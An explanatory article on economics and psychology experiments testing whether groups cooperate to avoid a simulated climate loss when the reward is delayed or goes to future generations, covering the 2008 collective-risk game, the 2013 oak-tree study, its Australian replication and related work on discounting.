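# Experiments on cooperation when the benefits come later or go to later generations

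## What is a collective-risk experiment, and where does time enter it?

A collective-risk experiment is a game that people play for real money, in a laboratory or online, in which group members must together give up a fixed sum to avoid a probable loss. Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists use these games to study climate change and other shared dangers that each party would prefer the others pay to address. In the earliest version, the people who paid also received the benefit, at the end of the same session. Later versions delay the benefit or give it to people who play after the payers have left, to reflect how climate policy and many other long-term projects work.

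### The public goods game

These experiments descend from the public goods game, in which each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to give to something the group shares. Hauert (2015), in *Honour, Shame and Climate Change*, describes a typical version. Four players each receive 20 tokens in every round and decide how many of them to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each of them gave. Every token in the pool thus becomes two tokens, which the four players split, so the giver gets half a token back. A player who gives *c* tokens earns

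20 − *c* + ½ × (total number of tokens in the pool).

If all four players give everything, each ends the round with 40 tokens. If nobody gives anything, each ends with 20. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 50 and leaves the others with 30 each. Whatever the others do, a token is worth twice as much to a player who keeps it as to one who puts it in the pool. Researchers call this a social dilemma because each player does best by holding back, but the group does worst if everyone holds back. They say that players who give "cooperate" and players who hold back "defect". According to Hauert, players usually give a lot at first, then give less from round to round until their gifts level off at a low amount.

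### The collective-risk game of 2008

In the standard public goods game, people cooperate to create a gain. With climate change, they face a possible loss, which they can prevent only by doing enough. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game around this situation in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*.

1. Six players each receive 40 euros.
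2. In each of ten rounds, every player decides whether to pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a climate account. The players then see what everyone has paid.
3. The target is 120 euros, half of the 240 euros that the group holds at the start. The fair share, meaning the payment per player that just meets the target if everyone does the same, is therefore 20 euros, or 2 euros a round.
4. If the account holds at least 120 euros after the tenth round, each player takes home whatever he or she did not pay in. The collected money buys a newspaper advertisement about climate protection.
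5. If the account falls short, the players do not get their payments back, and with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% they also lose everything they kept. Each group plays under only one of these risk levels and knows which one.

Game theorists classify this as a threshold public goods game, since a group either meets the target or fails. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later study with the same game, compares the target to the aim of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. The comparison is rough, because climate damage does not begin all at once at one temperature, but the sharp target makes it easy to see whether a group has succeeded.

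A player who cares only about the average amount of money he takes home should pay nothing if the target is out of reach. He then keeps his 40 euros only if the group escapes the loss, which at a risk of 90% is worth 4 euros on average. If the other five players have paid enough to leave only a small gap, he should be ready to pay up to 36 euros to close it, because he is then sure to keep the rest. The most he should pay is 20 euros at a risk of 50% and only 4 euros at a risk of 10%.

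| Risk of losing the rest after a missed target | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays 20 euros | Most a player should pay to close the gap | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 euros | 20 euros | 36 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 36 euros | 20 euros | 4 euros | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10%, then, a purely self-interested group does best to pay nothing, so it is not surprising that all ten groups failed. At 50%, paying to reach the target and paying nothing are worth the same on average. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models as players in a collective-risk game, likewise states that reaching the target is optimal when the risk is above one half.

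At 90%, half of the groups failed even though every player would have been five times better off if the group had succeeded (20 euros against 4). The game's equilibria explain why. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2017) points out that if identical players behave identically, the 90% game has exactly two equilibria. Either each player pays 20 euros in total, or nobody pays anything. When everyone else pays 20, a player who pays less makes the group miss its target and very probably loses the rest of their money. When nobody else pays, a player who pays all 40 of their euros still leaves the group 80 euros short. Once players expect either outcome, each has a reason to stick to it.

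A high risk therefore changes a selfish player's best choice. In the ordinary public goods game he should keep his money no matter what the others do. In the 90% game he should pay his share if he expects the others to pay theirs, and otherwise keep his money. To succeed, the players must be willing to pay and must also coordinate, which means each must trust enough of the others to pay. Doubt about what the others will do, which economists call strategic uncertainty, can make a group fail even when everyone in it wants to succeed.

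A group does worst when it narrowly misses the target. If it stops at 118 euros, a member who has paid 20 euros has a one-in-ten chance of keeping his other 20, which is worth 2 euros on average. Had nobody paid anything, he could have expected 4 euros. Milinski and colleagues report that the groups that failed at 90% risk missed the target only narrowly, so their members were in roughly this position.

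Players may also pay different amounts, which makes the number of equilibria very large. For example, three players could pay 30 euros each and the other three 10 euros each. This adds up to 120, and every player still does better than if nobody had paid. Each player would prefer to pay 10, and the ten rounds give them time to wait for others to pay more. Six players who each pay 4 euros collect 24 euros a round, so a group that has paid nothing after five rounds can still reach exactly 120. Vicens and colleagues note that the groups in the 2008 experiment were behind the pace of 12 euros a round until the end of the game, and that those that succeeded did so by raising their payments in the last rounds.

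The figure of one half is uncertain because it comes from only ten groups. With five successes in ten, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. When Vicens and colleagues repeated the game at 90% risk, all their groups reached the target. Their players paid more than the fair share in the early rounds and stopped once the target was secure. Vicens and colleagues conclude that the difference was not due to the public learning more about climate change in the decade between the experiments, since 91% of their participants failed a set of basic questions on the subject, even though the experiment took place in the week after the Paris climate summit of 2015. That seems right, though people may worry about the climate without being able to answer such questions. The comparison does show that the success rate at a given risk can differ greatly between experiments, so a result from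 a changed version of the game means little unless the same experimenters also ran the unchanged version.

Vicens and colleagues also gave some groups unequal starting sums, from 20 to 60 euros. These groups reached the target too, but the poorest players contributed about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. The target sets the total a group must raise but not how much each member contributes.

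### Who pays and who gains: Schelling's argument

In all the versions described so far, players collect the money they held back and the reward for success at the same moment. The environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet, in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, called this set-up optimistic. She argued that in climate change and most other real cases of collective risk, the gains from defection come quickly, while the rewards of cooperation may take decades to arrive. The 2008 game offers no simple way to delay the reward alone, because the money that a player protects by reaching the target is the money he did not pay in. Delaying only the reward requires a second sum of money, which Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues added in their 2013 experiment.

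The idea behind that experiment came from the economist and Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling. Economists who compare costs today with benefits in the distant future ordinarily use a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which a benefit counts for less the later it comes. The usual formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*,

where *ρ* is pure time preference (plain impatience), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* expresses how quickly an additional euro loses value to a person who is growing richer. With an impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% and *η* equal to 1, the rate is 3%, and a benefit of 100 euros a century from now counts for about 5 euros today. Without the impatience it would count for about 14 euros.

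Schelling (1995), in *Intergenerational discounting*, objected to applying either part of this formula to climate protection. Time preference is relevant when people postpone their own consumption, but a generation that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays for benefits that go to other people. Schelling saw this as a redistribution of income, which has little or nothing to do with impatience. He objected to the second part of the formula because people seldom deliberately redistribute income from the poorer to the richer, and later generations will probably be richer.

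In *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, Schelling (2000) returned to the question of who these other people are. He expected that, for at least the first fifty years, the developed countries would bear the costs of cutting emissions and the populations of today's undeveloped countries would receive the benefits. He concluded that climate protection is in effect a foreign aid programme, and that it should compete with more direct aid, which could help the very poor now instead of their much better-off descendants. Schelling thus rejects both impatience as a reason for neglecting later people and the idea that those who pay are saving for themselves, but his argument does not simply call for more spending on the climate.

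Schelling's 1995 essay was about how a government should weigh costs and benefits, but Milinski drew from it a prediction about how people behave. In *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, a Max Planck Society press release on the 2013 experiment, he said that the experiment was based on the essay. According to the release, people today have little motivation to act if their generation makes the effort and future generations gain. One can accept Schelling's account of who pays and who gains without accepting that prediction, since people do sometimes give money to strangers, and an experiment can test whether they do so here.

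### Three cases

Delay and the identity of the beneficiary are separate things, and experiments on cooperation over time combine them in different ways.

**The same players collect the reward later.** A group that meets the target receives its money after a few weeks, for example, instead of at once. This is the situation in which Schelling thought time preference was relevant, because the players give up money now to get money themselves later. The incentives of the 2008 game are weaker but still present. Each player has a selfish reason to contribute if he expects the others to contribute and does not discount the later sum too heavily.

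**Present and later players both gain.** Those who make the sacrifice share its benefits with people who come after them. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave players a 50% chance of passing a shared resource on to themselves in the next round of users. Much climate policy probably belongs here, since today's young adults would live through some of the warming it could prevent.

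**Only later players gain.** Here the players who contribute get nothing back, so a selfish player has no reason to contribute even if he is certain that all the others will. In the intergenerational goods game of Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), for example, successive groups draw on one resource, and a group that takes too much harms the groups after it but loses nothing itself. Each group is called a "generation", although its members are usually strangers to the next group, not their parents. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, stress that later generations cannot bargain with, vote against or punish people who have already made their decision, as the injured parties can in most social dilemmas. They therefore depend entirely on what those people value.

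### Temporal, social and intergenerational discounting

Two well-documented tendencies could make people pay less in these cases. Temporal discounting means valuing a benefit less because it comes later. It can do damage even where no conflict between people exists: Jacquet cites a 1973 paper by the mathematician Colin Clark, who showed that the private owner of a natural resource may overexploit it if he discounts the future heavily enough. Social discounting means valuing a benefit less because it goes to someone more distant from oneself. Psychologists often fit both tendencies with the same curve,

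value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × distance),

in which the distance is either a delay or a person's place on a list that runs from one's closest relations to near-strangers, and *k* is larger for people who discount more steeply. Schelling had already remarked that time may serve as a kind of distance, alongside geography, culture and kinship, and he suggested the word "depreciation" for the lower value that people put on remote beneficiaries.

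Intergenerational discounting combines the two. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, define it as a preference for smaller benefits to oneself now over larger benefits to other people in the future. They describe a 2008 experiment in which the psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni varied both kinds of distance. She gave university staff $7 each and asked how much they would leave to another participant, who would receive the gift with 50% added. The staff believed that the recipient would take part either the same day or in six months, and was either a colleague at their own university or a student at a different one. They left less to recipients who were further away in time, and less to those who were further away socially.

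Each of Wade-Benzoni's participants decided alone, and the gift arrived whatever anyone else did. Neither is true in a group game with a target, which makes the terms for discounting harder to interpret. Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues use "intragenerational discounting" for the fall in cooperation when the same players collect the reward later, and "intergenerational discounting" for the fall when the reward goes to later people instead of the players. Both terms describe the behavior of groups, and a group may cooperate less for more than one reason. One player may pay nothing because he does not care about later people. Another may care a great deal but suspect that the other five do not, so he expects the group to miss its target and sees no point in wasting his 20 euros. The climate account looks the same in either case. According to Bayle and colleagues, the experiments before their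 own could not distinguish these two reasons.

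## What happens when the reward for success is delayed or passed to later generations?

In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) gave each player two sums so that they could delay the reward for success without delaying the gain from contributing less. Each player pays into the climate account from a fund of 40 euros and takes home whatever is left after the game, even if the group fails. Each player also has a claim to a reward of 45 euros, which cannot be spent during the game. If the account holds at least 120 euros after the tenth round, the reward is safe. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that the group loses it.

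The other rules were the same as in 2008, with six players, ten rounds and payments of 0, 2 or 4 euros. Jacquet, writing for Edge, points out that no player could reach the target alone and that the group had to fail if a majority paid nothing. Two players who paid everything they had would raise only 80 euros, while three would raise exactly the 120 needed. The players were anonymous and could not punish or reward one another.

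The researchers ran the game in three versions, which differ only in what happens to the 45 euros:

- In the next-day condition, players whose group has kept the reward receive it in cash the day after the game.
- In the seven-week condition, the same players receive the same sum in cash seven weeks later.
- In the tree condition, the players never receive the money. The researchers spend it on planting oaks, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and whose wood, according to the Max Planck Society, will be a valuable building material for future generations.

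The first two conditions together measure intragenerational discounting, and the comparison of cash with trees measures intergenerational discounting.

### When is it worth paying?

We can calculate how much a player must value the reward for paying to make sense. Let *w* be the value to a player, in euros today, of one euro of the reward. Then *w* is 1 for a player who values the reward as much as cash in hand, and 0 for a player who does not care about it.

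If everyone pays the fair share of 20 euros, the reward is certain and each player ends up with

20 + 45*w*.

If nobody pays, each player keeps the whole fund and has a one-in-ten chance of the reward, which gives

40 + 0.1 × 45*w* = 40 + 4.5*w*.

The two are equal when 40.5*w* = 20, so cooperation is worth more only if *w* is above about 0.49. A single player faces the same comparison if he expects the other five to pay 100 euros in total, because the group then succeeds only if he pays 20 euros himself.

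Players seldom know whether the others will pay. Suppose a player thinks that the other five will pay their combined 100 euros with probability *p*, and that otherwise the group will miss the target whatever he does. Paying 20 euros raises his chance of the reward by 0.9*p*, which is worth 40.5*wp* to him, so he should pay only if *p* is above 0.49 ÷ *w*. The more he discounts the reward, the more confident he must be that the others will pay. This is a simplification, since real players decide round by round and watch each other.

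| Value of one euro of the reward (*w*) | Everyone pays 20 euros | Nobody pays | Confidence in the others needed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.00 euros | 44.50 euros | 49% |
| 0.8 | 56.00 euros | 43.60 euros | 62% |
| 0.6 | 47.00 euros | 42.70 euros | 82% |
| 0.49 | about 42 euros | about 42 euros | 100% |
| 0 | 20.00 euros | 40.00 euros | no confidence is enough |

For the seven-week condition, a *w* below 0.49 would mean that a player's money loses more than half its value to him over the 49-day wait. On the discounting curve from the previous section, this corresponds to a *k* above about 0.021 per day, at which 100 euros in a year would be worth less than 12 euros today. Some players may be that impatient, but it is hard to believe that most are, so impatience alone should seldom make cooperation a bad deal. Milder impatience can still discourage cooperation, because a player who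 values the later money at 80% must be 62% sure of the others instead of 49%. Doubt about whether the researchers will really pay, or the nuisance of coming back for the money, would also lower *w*.

In the tree condition, *w* is the amount of his own cash that a player would give up to have one euro spent on oaks. For a purely selfish player it is zero, and he takes home 20 euros if he pays his share and 40 if he does not. The group's 120 euros secure 270 euros' worth of trees, which it would otherwise lose nine times out of ten, so each additional euro of trees costs the group about 49 cents on average. A player who cares somewhat about the trees, but not enough to donate to a tree-planting charity, might still find this worth paying for.

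The six players may value the trees differently. Each should pay at most 40.5*w* to close a gap, or his whole fund if that is less, and the group can reach the target if these maximum amounts total at least 120 euros. Three players who value the trees as highly as cash could reach it without the other three, but they would have no money left.

### What the groups did

Altogether, 32 groups (192 people) took part. The table combines group counts from slides by Hauert, a co-author, with mean totals from the Max Planck Society. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the group counts.

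| Condition | Groups that reached the target | Likely range of the true success rate | Mean total per group | Mean per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 108 euros | 18.00 euros |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 11 | 11% to 69% | 83 euros | 13.80 euros |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | 0% to 28% | 57 euros | 9.50 euros |

The Max Planck Society reports that four out of ten groups succeeded in the seven-week condition. Hauert's figure is more likely to be right, since his chart of the individual groups shows four successes and seven failures.

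In the seven-week condition, the four successful groups paid at least 120 euros each, so the seven that failed cannot have averaged much more than 62 euros, which is close to the average in the tree condition. The delay seems to have divided the groups into some that cooperated fully and others that mostly gave up far from the target, as one would expect in a game with two equilibria.

All eleven tree groups failed, but they gave up about a quarter of their funds on average, which purely selfish players would not have done. Hauert stresses that the sums were substantial even in this condition. One group reached 116 euros, 4 euros short of the target. Closing that gap is worthwhile for any player who values a euro of trees at more than about 10 cents (4 ÷ 40.5), so it would be odd to conclude that nobody in that group cared about the trees. The players decide simultaneously, and each may have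 counted on someone else to pay a little more in the last round.

Hauert also sorts the individual payments into selfish (0 euros), fair-share (2 euros) and altruistic (4 euros). Selfish payments were significantly more common and altruistic payments significantly rarer in the seven-week and tree conditions than in the next-day condition. Fair-share payments did not differ significantly in number. The labels describe the size of a payment, not the motive. In the next-day condition, a player may pay 4 euros purely out of self-interest, to make up for someone who paid nothing and protect his own 45 euros.

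According to Hauert's slides, 260 oaks were also planted in the Dodauer Forst, a forest in northern Germany, although no group had reached the target. This was possible because a group that fails still has a one-in-ten chance of keeping its reward.

### How strong is the evidence?

Members of a group influence one another, so the most cautious analysis treats each group as a single observation that either reaches the target or does not. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, then gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had the same success rate.

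If the reward condition made no difference, the probability of a gap as large as the one between next-day cash and trees (7 of 10 against 0 of 11) would be about 0.001, so the collapse of cooperation in the tree condition is very unlikely to be due to chance. For next-day cash against cash after seven weeks (7 of 10 against 4 of 11), the probability is about 0.20, close to the 0.19 that Hauert reports. A gap that large would appear in about one in five such experiments even if the delay had no effect. For seven-week cash against trees, the probability is about 0.09, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

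Jacquet and colleagues fairly describe the effect of the seven-week delay as "weaker by comparison". In an article for Edge, Jacquet goes further, writing that cooperation "significantly declines" when its rewards are delayed. Her data support this only if the oak trees count as a delayed reward, and the trees differ from next-day cash in much more than timing.

The experiment was too small to show whether a seven-week delay harms cooperation. The success rate fell by about half, the mean total fell by 25 euros, and selfish payments became more common, so it would be wrong to conclude that the delay does no harm. If the true success rates were 70% and 36%, researchers would need roughly thirty groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about three times as many as Jacquet and colleagues had.

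### The replication in Australia

Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the next-day condition and the tree condition at the University of Western Australia, using the same amounts in dollars. They randomly assigned ten groups to each condition. Another ten groups played for trees after reading messages about the legacy they would leave to later generations, and seven of those groups reached the target. The 180 participants came from the campus community and were 21 years old on average.

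Hurlstone and colleagues made the benefit to later generations concrete. They told players in the tree condition that a successful group would pay for 72 trees, 12 per player, which would store carbon dioxide for at least 80 years. Each player also received a letter, signed by the chief investigator, promising that a reforestation charity would get the money, so they had little reason to doubt that the trees were real.

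Nine of the ten groups reached the target when the reward was cash the next day, and two of ten when it was trees. An exact test puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about 0.005. The average group paid 116.80 dollars in the next-day condition and 77.20 dollars in the tree condition. (The next-day mean is below the target even though nine groups met it, because the tenth paid at most 88 dollars.)

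The replication therefore reproduced the large fall in cooperation, but not the finding that no group succeeds when only later generations gain. The difference between 0 of 11 groups in Germany and 2 of 10 in the replication is well within the range of chance, since a true success rate of 20% would produce no successes in eleven groups about one time in twelve. Across both studies, 16 of 20 groups succeeded with next-day cash and 2 of 21 with trees. The replication did not include the seven-week condition, so the evidence for it in this game still comes only from the eleven German groups.

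The Australian data also show how cooperation broke down. A group of six makes 60 payments over ten rounds, and Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many of them were 0, 2 or 4 dollars:

| Payment | Cash the next day | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 11.7 | 28.9 |
| 2 dollars (fair share) | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| 4 dollars | 10.1 | 7.5 |

Players in both conditions behaved much alike in the first round. In the tree condition, payments of nothing overtook fair-share payments after the third round and became more common from then on. Jacquet had also noticed that many of her players invested in the trees at first. Participants evidently did not dismiss later generations at the outset, but it is unclear from the counts whether they then lost interest in the trees or lost faith in the other players.

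After the game, players rated the human contribution to climate change on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 78 in the next-day condition and 67 in the tree condition. Players who gave higher ratings also paid more, so a chance difference in opinions could have made the tree groups less generous. Hurlstone and colleagues found that the difference in payments remained after they allowed for beliefs. Their check treats the six members of a group as independent, and people who have just kept their money may play down the problem afterwards. Despite these weaknesses, the check makes it unlikely that the players' opinions explain the fall from nine successes to two.

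More surprisingly, players in the tree condition reported feeling more connected to future generations than players in the next-day condition (5.10 against 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 7), yet they paid less. The talk of trees and the next generation had apparently made them think about later people, but this was not enough for most groups to reach the target.

### What the tree condition changes at once

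The seven-week condition differs from the next-day condition only in the date of payment, while the tree condition differs from the next-day condition in at least five ways.

| | Cash the next day | Cash after seven weeks | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the benefit arrives | after one day | after seven weeks | over several decades |
| Who receives it | the six players | the six players | mainly other people |
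| What form it takes | money | money | stored carbon, wood and forest |
| How many people share it | six | six | a very large number |
| What a player takes home if all pay the fair share | 65 euros | 65 euros | 20 euros |

The factors in the rows after the first two could explain much of the fall in cooperation, although the name "intergenerational discounting" suggests that the first two explain it.

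The change from money to trees matters because players may value 45 euros' worth of oaks differently from 45 euros in cash. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, described the trees in its account of the experiment as a reward in a different currency. A player might care a great deal about his descendants but doubt that a few oaks will help them much. His *w* would then be low for reasons unrelated to discounting the future.

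Jacquet and colleagues say that the benefits in the tree condition are "spread over a much larger number of potential beneficiaries". The 270 euros that each successful group produces would be a noticeable 45 euros each if divided among six players, but less than a thirtieth of a cent each if spread evenly over a million people. Many people find it easier to make a sacrifice that visibly helps one person than one that imperceptibly helps a multitude, though someone who simply adds up benefits should not mind how thinly they are spread.

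A cooperative player who gives up 20 euros goes home with 65 in the next-day condition but 20 in the tree condition. The most a player can take home is also lower in the tree condition (40 euros instead of 85), and people may be less generous when they have less.

A few more conditions could separate these influences. Paying 45 euros in cash the next day to each of six strangers would change the beneficiaries and the players' own earnings but keep the timing, the currency and the number of beneficiaries the same. Planting trees in both a near and a distant future could vary the delay on its own. Neither Jacquet and colleagues nor Hurlstone and colleagues ran such conditions. The same limitation applies to a looser experiment by Alvi, Salman and colleagues (2023), *Intergenerational and intragenerational preferences in a developing country to avoid climate change*, in which only one of 11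 pairs of Pakistani students gave up a cash payment in favour of trees.

The design is defensible because real climate policy also combines all these features. Its benefits come late, go mostly to other people, take the form of avoided damage instead of cash, and are spread thinly over billions of people. The tree condition is a reasonable test of whether groups cooperate in such circumstances, and the 21 groups mostly did not. But it is a poor guide to increasing cooperation. If the thin spread of benefits is to blame, it might help to show people whom they are helping. If players dislike investing in trees, a different investment might do better. If they care little about later people, neither would help much.

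### What the payments bought

Shortly after the experiment appeared, the journalist and physicist Joe Romm raised a more basic objection in *Study Shows Why We Need A Carbon Tax, Not R&D* (2013). He pointed out that the players' contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate protection, not for climate protection itself. He thought even a moderately informed person would recognise this as a poor investment. He added that nobody solves the climate problem by planting trees, and that the German participants probably knew this. He thought the design might be too narrow to support general conclusions about climate change.

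The objection has some force, but the advertisement was the same in all conditions, so it cannot by itself explain why seven groups succeeded in one and none in another. If a player values a euro of advertising at *v* euros, paying 20 euros costs him only 20 × (1 − *v*). The break-even value of the reward then falls from 0.49, the figure for a player who considers the advertisement worthless, to 0.49 × (1 − *v*), or about 0.40 if *v* is 0.2. The low opinion of advertising that Romm attributes to the players would make cooperation somewhat harder in every condition, including the one with next-day cash, where most groups still succeeded.

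Romm is right to question the step from the game to the climate. Money spent on cutting emissions itself reduces the damage, whereas in the game the researchers hand out the benefit once the account reaches a certain sum. Someone who would gladly pay for insulation or wind turbines might not want to pay for an advertisement to trigger a donation of oaks. The 57 euros in the tree condition are therefore weak evidence of how much people would spend on protecting the climate for their descendants, although the difference between 57 and 108 euros is some evidence of the effect of taking the reward away from the players.

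Jacquet and colleagues concluded that climate negotiations need powerful short-term incentives such as punishment, reward or reputation. Romm read the result as an argument for a carbon tax that returns its revenue to citizens, and criticised a *Time* article that took it as an argument for cheap clean energy over policies that make dirty energy more expensive. Jochem Marotzke, a climate scientist and co-author, suggested to the Max Planck Society that countries could profit from exporting climate-friendly technology. The experiment provides no basis for choosing between these proposals, because none of its conditions included such an incentive. Marotzke also said that pointing to the benefits for future generations is not enough, which was true of the groups he had studied. In the Australian experiment, however, most of the groups that read about their legacy reached the target, even though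 they received no extra money for doing so.

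## Does delay alone weaken cooperation when the same people collect the benefit?

Fewer groups reached the target when Jacquet and colleagues paid the reward after seven weeks instead of the next day, but impatience cannot explain much of that drop. Players would need a constant discount rate of about 19,000% a year for impatience alone to make contributing not worthwhile. Anyone that impatient would prefer one euro tomorrow to 100 euros a year later.

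Most people are far more patient. In *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context*, Kölle and Lauer (2020) had students in Cologne choose between 50 euros the next day and larger sums after twelve months. The median student wanted 30 to 32.5% extra for the wait. At that rate, a euro due in seven weeks is worth about 96 cents today. In the 2013 game, a player who discounts this much should pay his share if he is at least 51% sure that the others will pay theirs. For a player who does not discount, the threshold is 49%.

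The fall may be partly due to chance, because so few groups took part. If it is real, doubt about the payment could have contributed. A player who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the money will never come must be about 57% sure that the others will do their part for paying to be worthwhile. Doubt alone would make paying a bad deal only if the player thought the researchers were about as likely to break their promise as to keep it, which seems unlikely with a university laboratory.

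Greater pessimism about the other players could reduce cooperation much more. Suppose that each of the other five pays his fair share with the same probability, independently of the rest, and that nobody makes up for a player who does not. If each is 90% likely to pay, all five pay 59% of the time and a player should join in, but at 85% all five pay only 44% of the time and he should keep his money. So a player may have good reason to hold back if he suspects that the others care slightly less about money in seven weeks. Real groups can reassure one another over ten rounds, but small doubts still have a large effect because the group must reach a target.

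### A year's wait in the public goods game

Kölle and Lauer measured such expectations directly. Their 248 students played the standard public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a doubled pool. They made their decisions without learning what anyone else had done, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate. Some received the tokens they had kept after one day and others after twelve months, and the researchers varied the date of the payment from the pool in the same way.

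| Payment of tokens kept | Payment from the pool | Average contribution | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | After 1 day | 9.6 tokens | 22% | 25% |
| After 1 day | After 12 months | 4.6 tokens | 46% | 5% |
| After 12 months | After 1 day | 16.4 tokens | 9% | 71% |
| After 12 months | After 12 months | close to 9.6 tokens | 32% | 33% |

Delaying the benefit cut contributions by half (p < 0.001). Delaying both payments made no significant difference, so a distant date does not in itself discourage people from contributing. They give less when the sacrifice comes before the return, and more when the order is reversed.

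The researchers tried to make the later money as credible and convenient as the earlier money. They ordered all the bank transfers on the day of the experiment, including those dated a year ahead, and gave each student a signed list of the payments due. Doubt about payment is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though it remains possible.

A selfish student should give nothing whether the pool pays out tomorrow or in a year. But the delay makes generosity more expensive. If a token due in a year is worth *d* tokens today, giving one token away costs the giver

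1 − ½ × *d*,

because half a token comes back to him a year later. For a perfectly patient student the cost is 0.50. For the median student, whose *d* is about 0.76, it is 0.62. The more impatient students did cut their contributions more. Among the least patient third, the average was 6.0 tokens lower with the delayed benefit than without it. Among the most patient third it was 3.3 tokens lower, which is not a statistically significant difference in so small a group.

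The students also expected less of each other when the benefit was delayed. Kölle and Lauer paid them for accurate guesses about their group's average contribution. With no delay, the students expected about 10 tokens and gave nearly that much. With the delay, they expected about 7 and gave 4.6. The delay did not make them less certain of their guesses.

Lower expectations matter because most people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. To separate expectations from willingness to cooperate, the researchers also asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution of the other three. About 70% were conditional cooperators, with or without the delay. But when the benefit came a year later, students gave on average 1.6 fewer tokens for the same contributions by the others. Another 374 students rated how socially appropriate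 each contribution was, and they considered it most appropriate to match the others regardless of when the payments came. People evidently knew what was expected of them but contributed less when the benefit was delayed. Kölle and Lauer (2024) kept this explanation in the final version of their study, published in *Management Science*.

In a second experiment, Kölle and Lauer looked for the return that would make up for a year's delay. By their estimate, each token in the pool would have to pay every member 0.96 tokens instead of 0.5, an increase of 92%. An increase of only about 31% would compensate the median student for his own impatience. They attribute most of the 92% to the students expecting less of one another. The estimate is rough, because the highest return they offered was 0.9, but it indicates that a subsidy based only on people's discount rates would be far too small.

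### Do other experiments agree?

*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) states that delay typically reduces cooperation even when the benefits go to the people who paid for them, and cites five studies. Two are the 2013 climate game and an early version of Kölle and Lauer's experiment. The other three concern shared resources or funds that carry over from round to round. For example, a farmer who pumps groundwater lowers the water table, which raises everyone's costs in later periods. In these games, choices in one round also change what players can earn in later rounds, so a fall in cooperation may not be caused by the delay.

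Kölle and Lauer cite a classroom experiment in which Deck and Jahedi delayed the benefits of cooperation by two weeks. Cooperation fell significantly in both games, a prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player always defects, and a stag hunt, in which he cooperates if he expects the other player to. The stag hunt has the same basic structure as the collective-risk game. At the discount rate of the median Cologne student, money loses only about 1% of its value in two weeks, so something besides ordinary impatience must have contributed to the drop here too.

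The evidence suggests that delay alone weakens cooperation, but it is uneven. The large, well-controlled effect comes from a game without a target in which the benefit was delayed by a year. For games with a target and a delay of weeks, the only evidence is from the eleven German groups and a classroom experiment.

### Damage that arrives two rounds late

Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari (2017), in *Climate change*, studied what happens when the consequences of a choice appear some rounds later but everyone is paid the same day, unlike in the experiments so far, where players waited for their money. The 180 participants, at the University of Bologna, played in groups of four. In every round each player chose an emission level *e* between 1 and 18 and earned 100 × ln(*e*) points plus a fixed amount, which was larger for the two "rich" members of the group. Each unit that any player emitted reduced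 every group member's earnings by about 8.3 points.

A player who emits *e* units earns roughly 100 ÷ *e* points from the last one. Each unit also causes a loss of 8.3 points to him and 33.4 points to the whole group, including him. A player who considers only his own earnings therefore emits 12 units, while the group does best when each player emits 3. After each round there was a 92% chance of another, so players could hope that restraint now would lead to restraint from the others later.

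The researchers compared three kinds of damage:

- **Immediate.** The damage came in the same round as the emissions.
- **Delayed.** The damage came two rounds later and was 18% larger, to balance the 15% chance that the game would end before it arrived.
- **Random.** Each player faced a separate risk of losing 830 points. The risk rose by about one percentage point for every unit that the group emitted.

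| Damage | Average emissions per player | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 9.4 | no clear trend |
| Delayed by two rounds | 7.9 | rising by about 0.09 units a round |
| Random | 8.5 | no clear trend |

Delay did not harm cooperation overall. Players with delayed damage emitted less than players with immediate damage, although the size and reliability of the difference depend on the statistical method. The difference is significant in a rank test (p = 0.011), but in a regression that controls for the length and order of the games, it is 1.2 units and only marginally significant. Both methods treat each group as independent, but the same 60 people in each condition regrouped for several games, so the evidence is weaker than the number of groups suggests.

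This result does not conflict with Kölle and Lauer's. Participants in Bologna did not have to wait for their money, and the researchers enlarged the delayed damage so that emitting cost as much on average as it did without the delay. The Bologna experiment measures how people behave when they cannot immediately see the effects of their actions.

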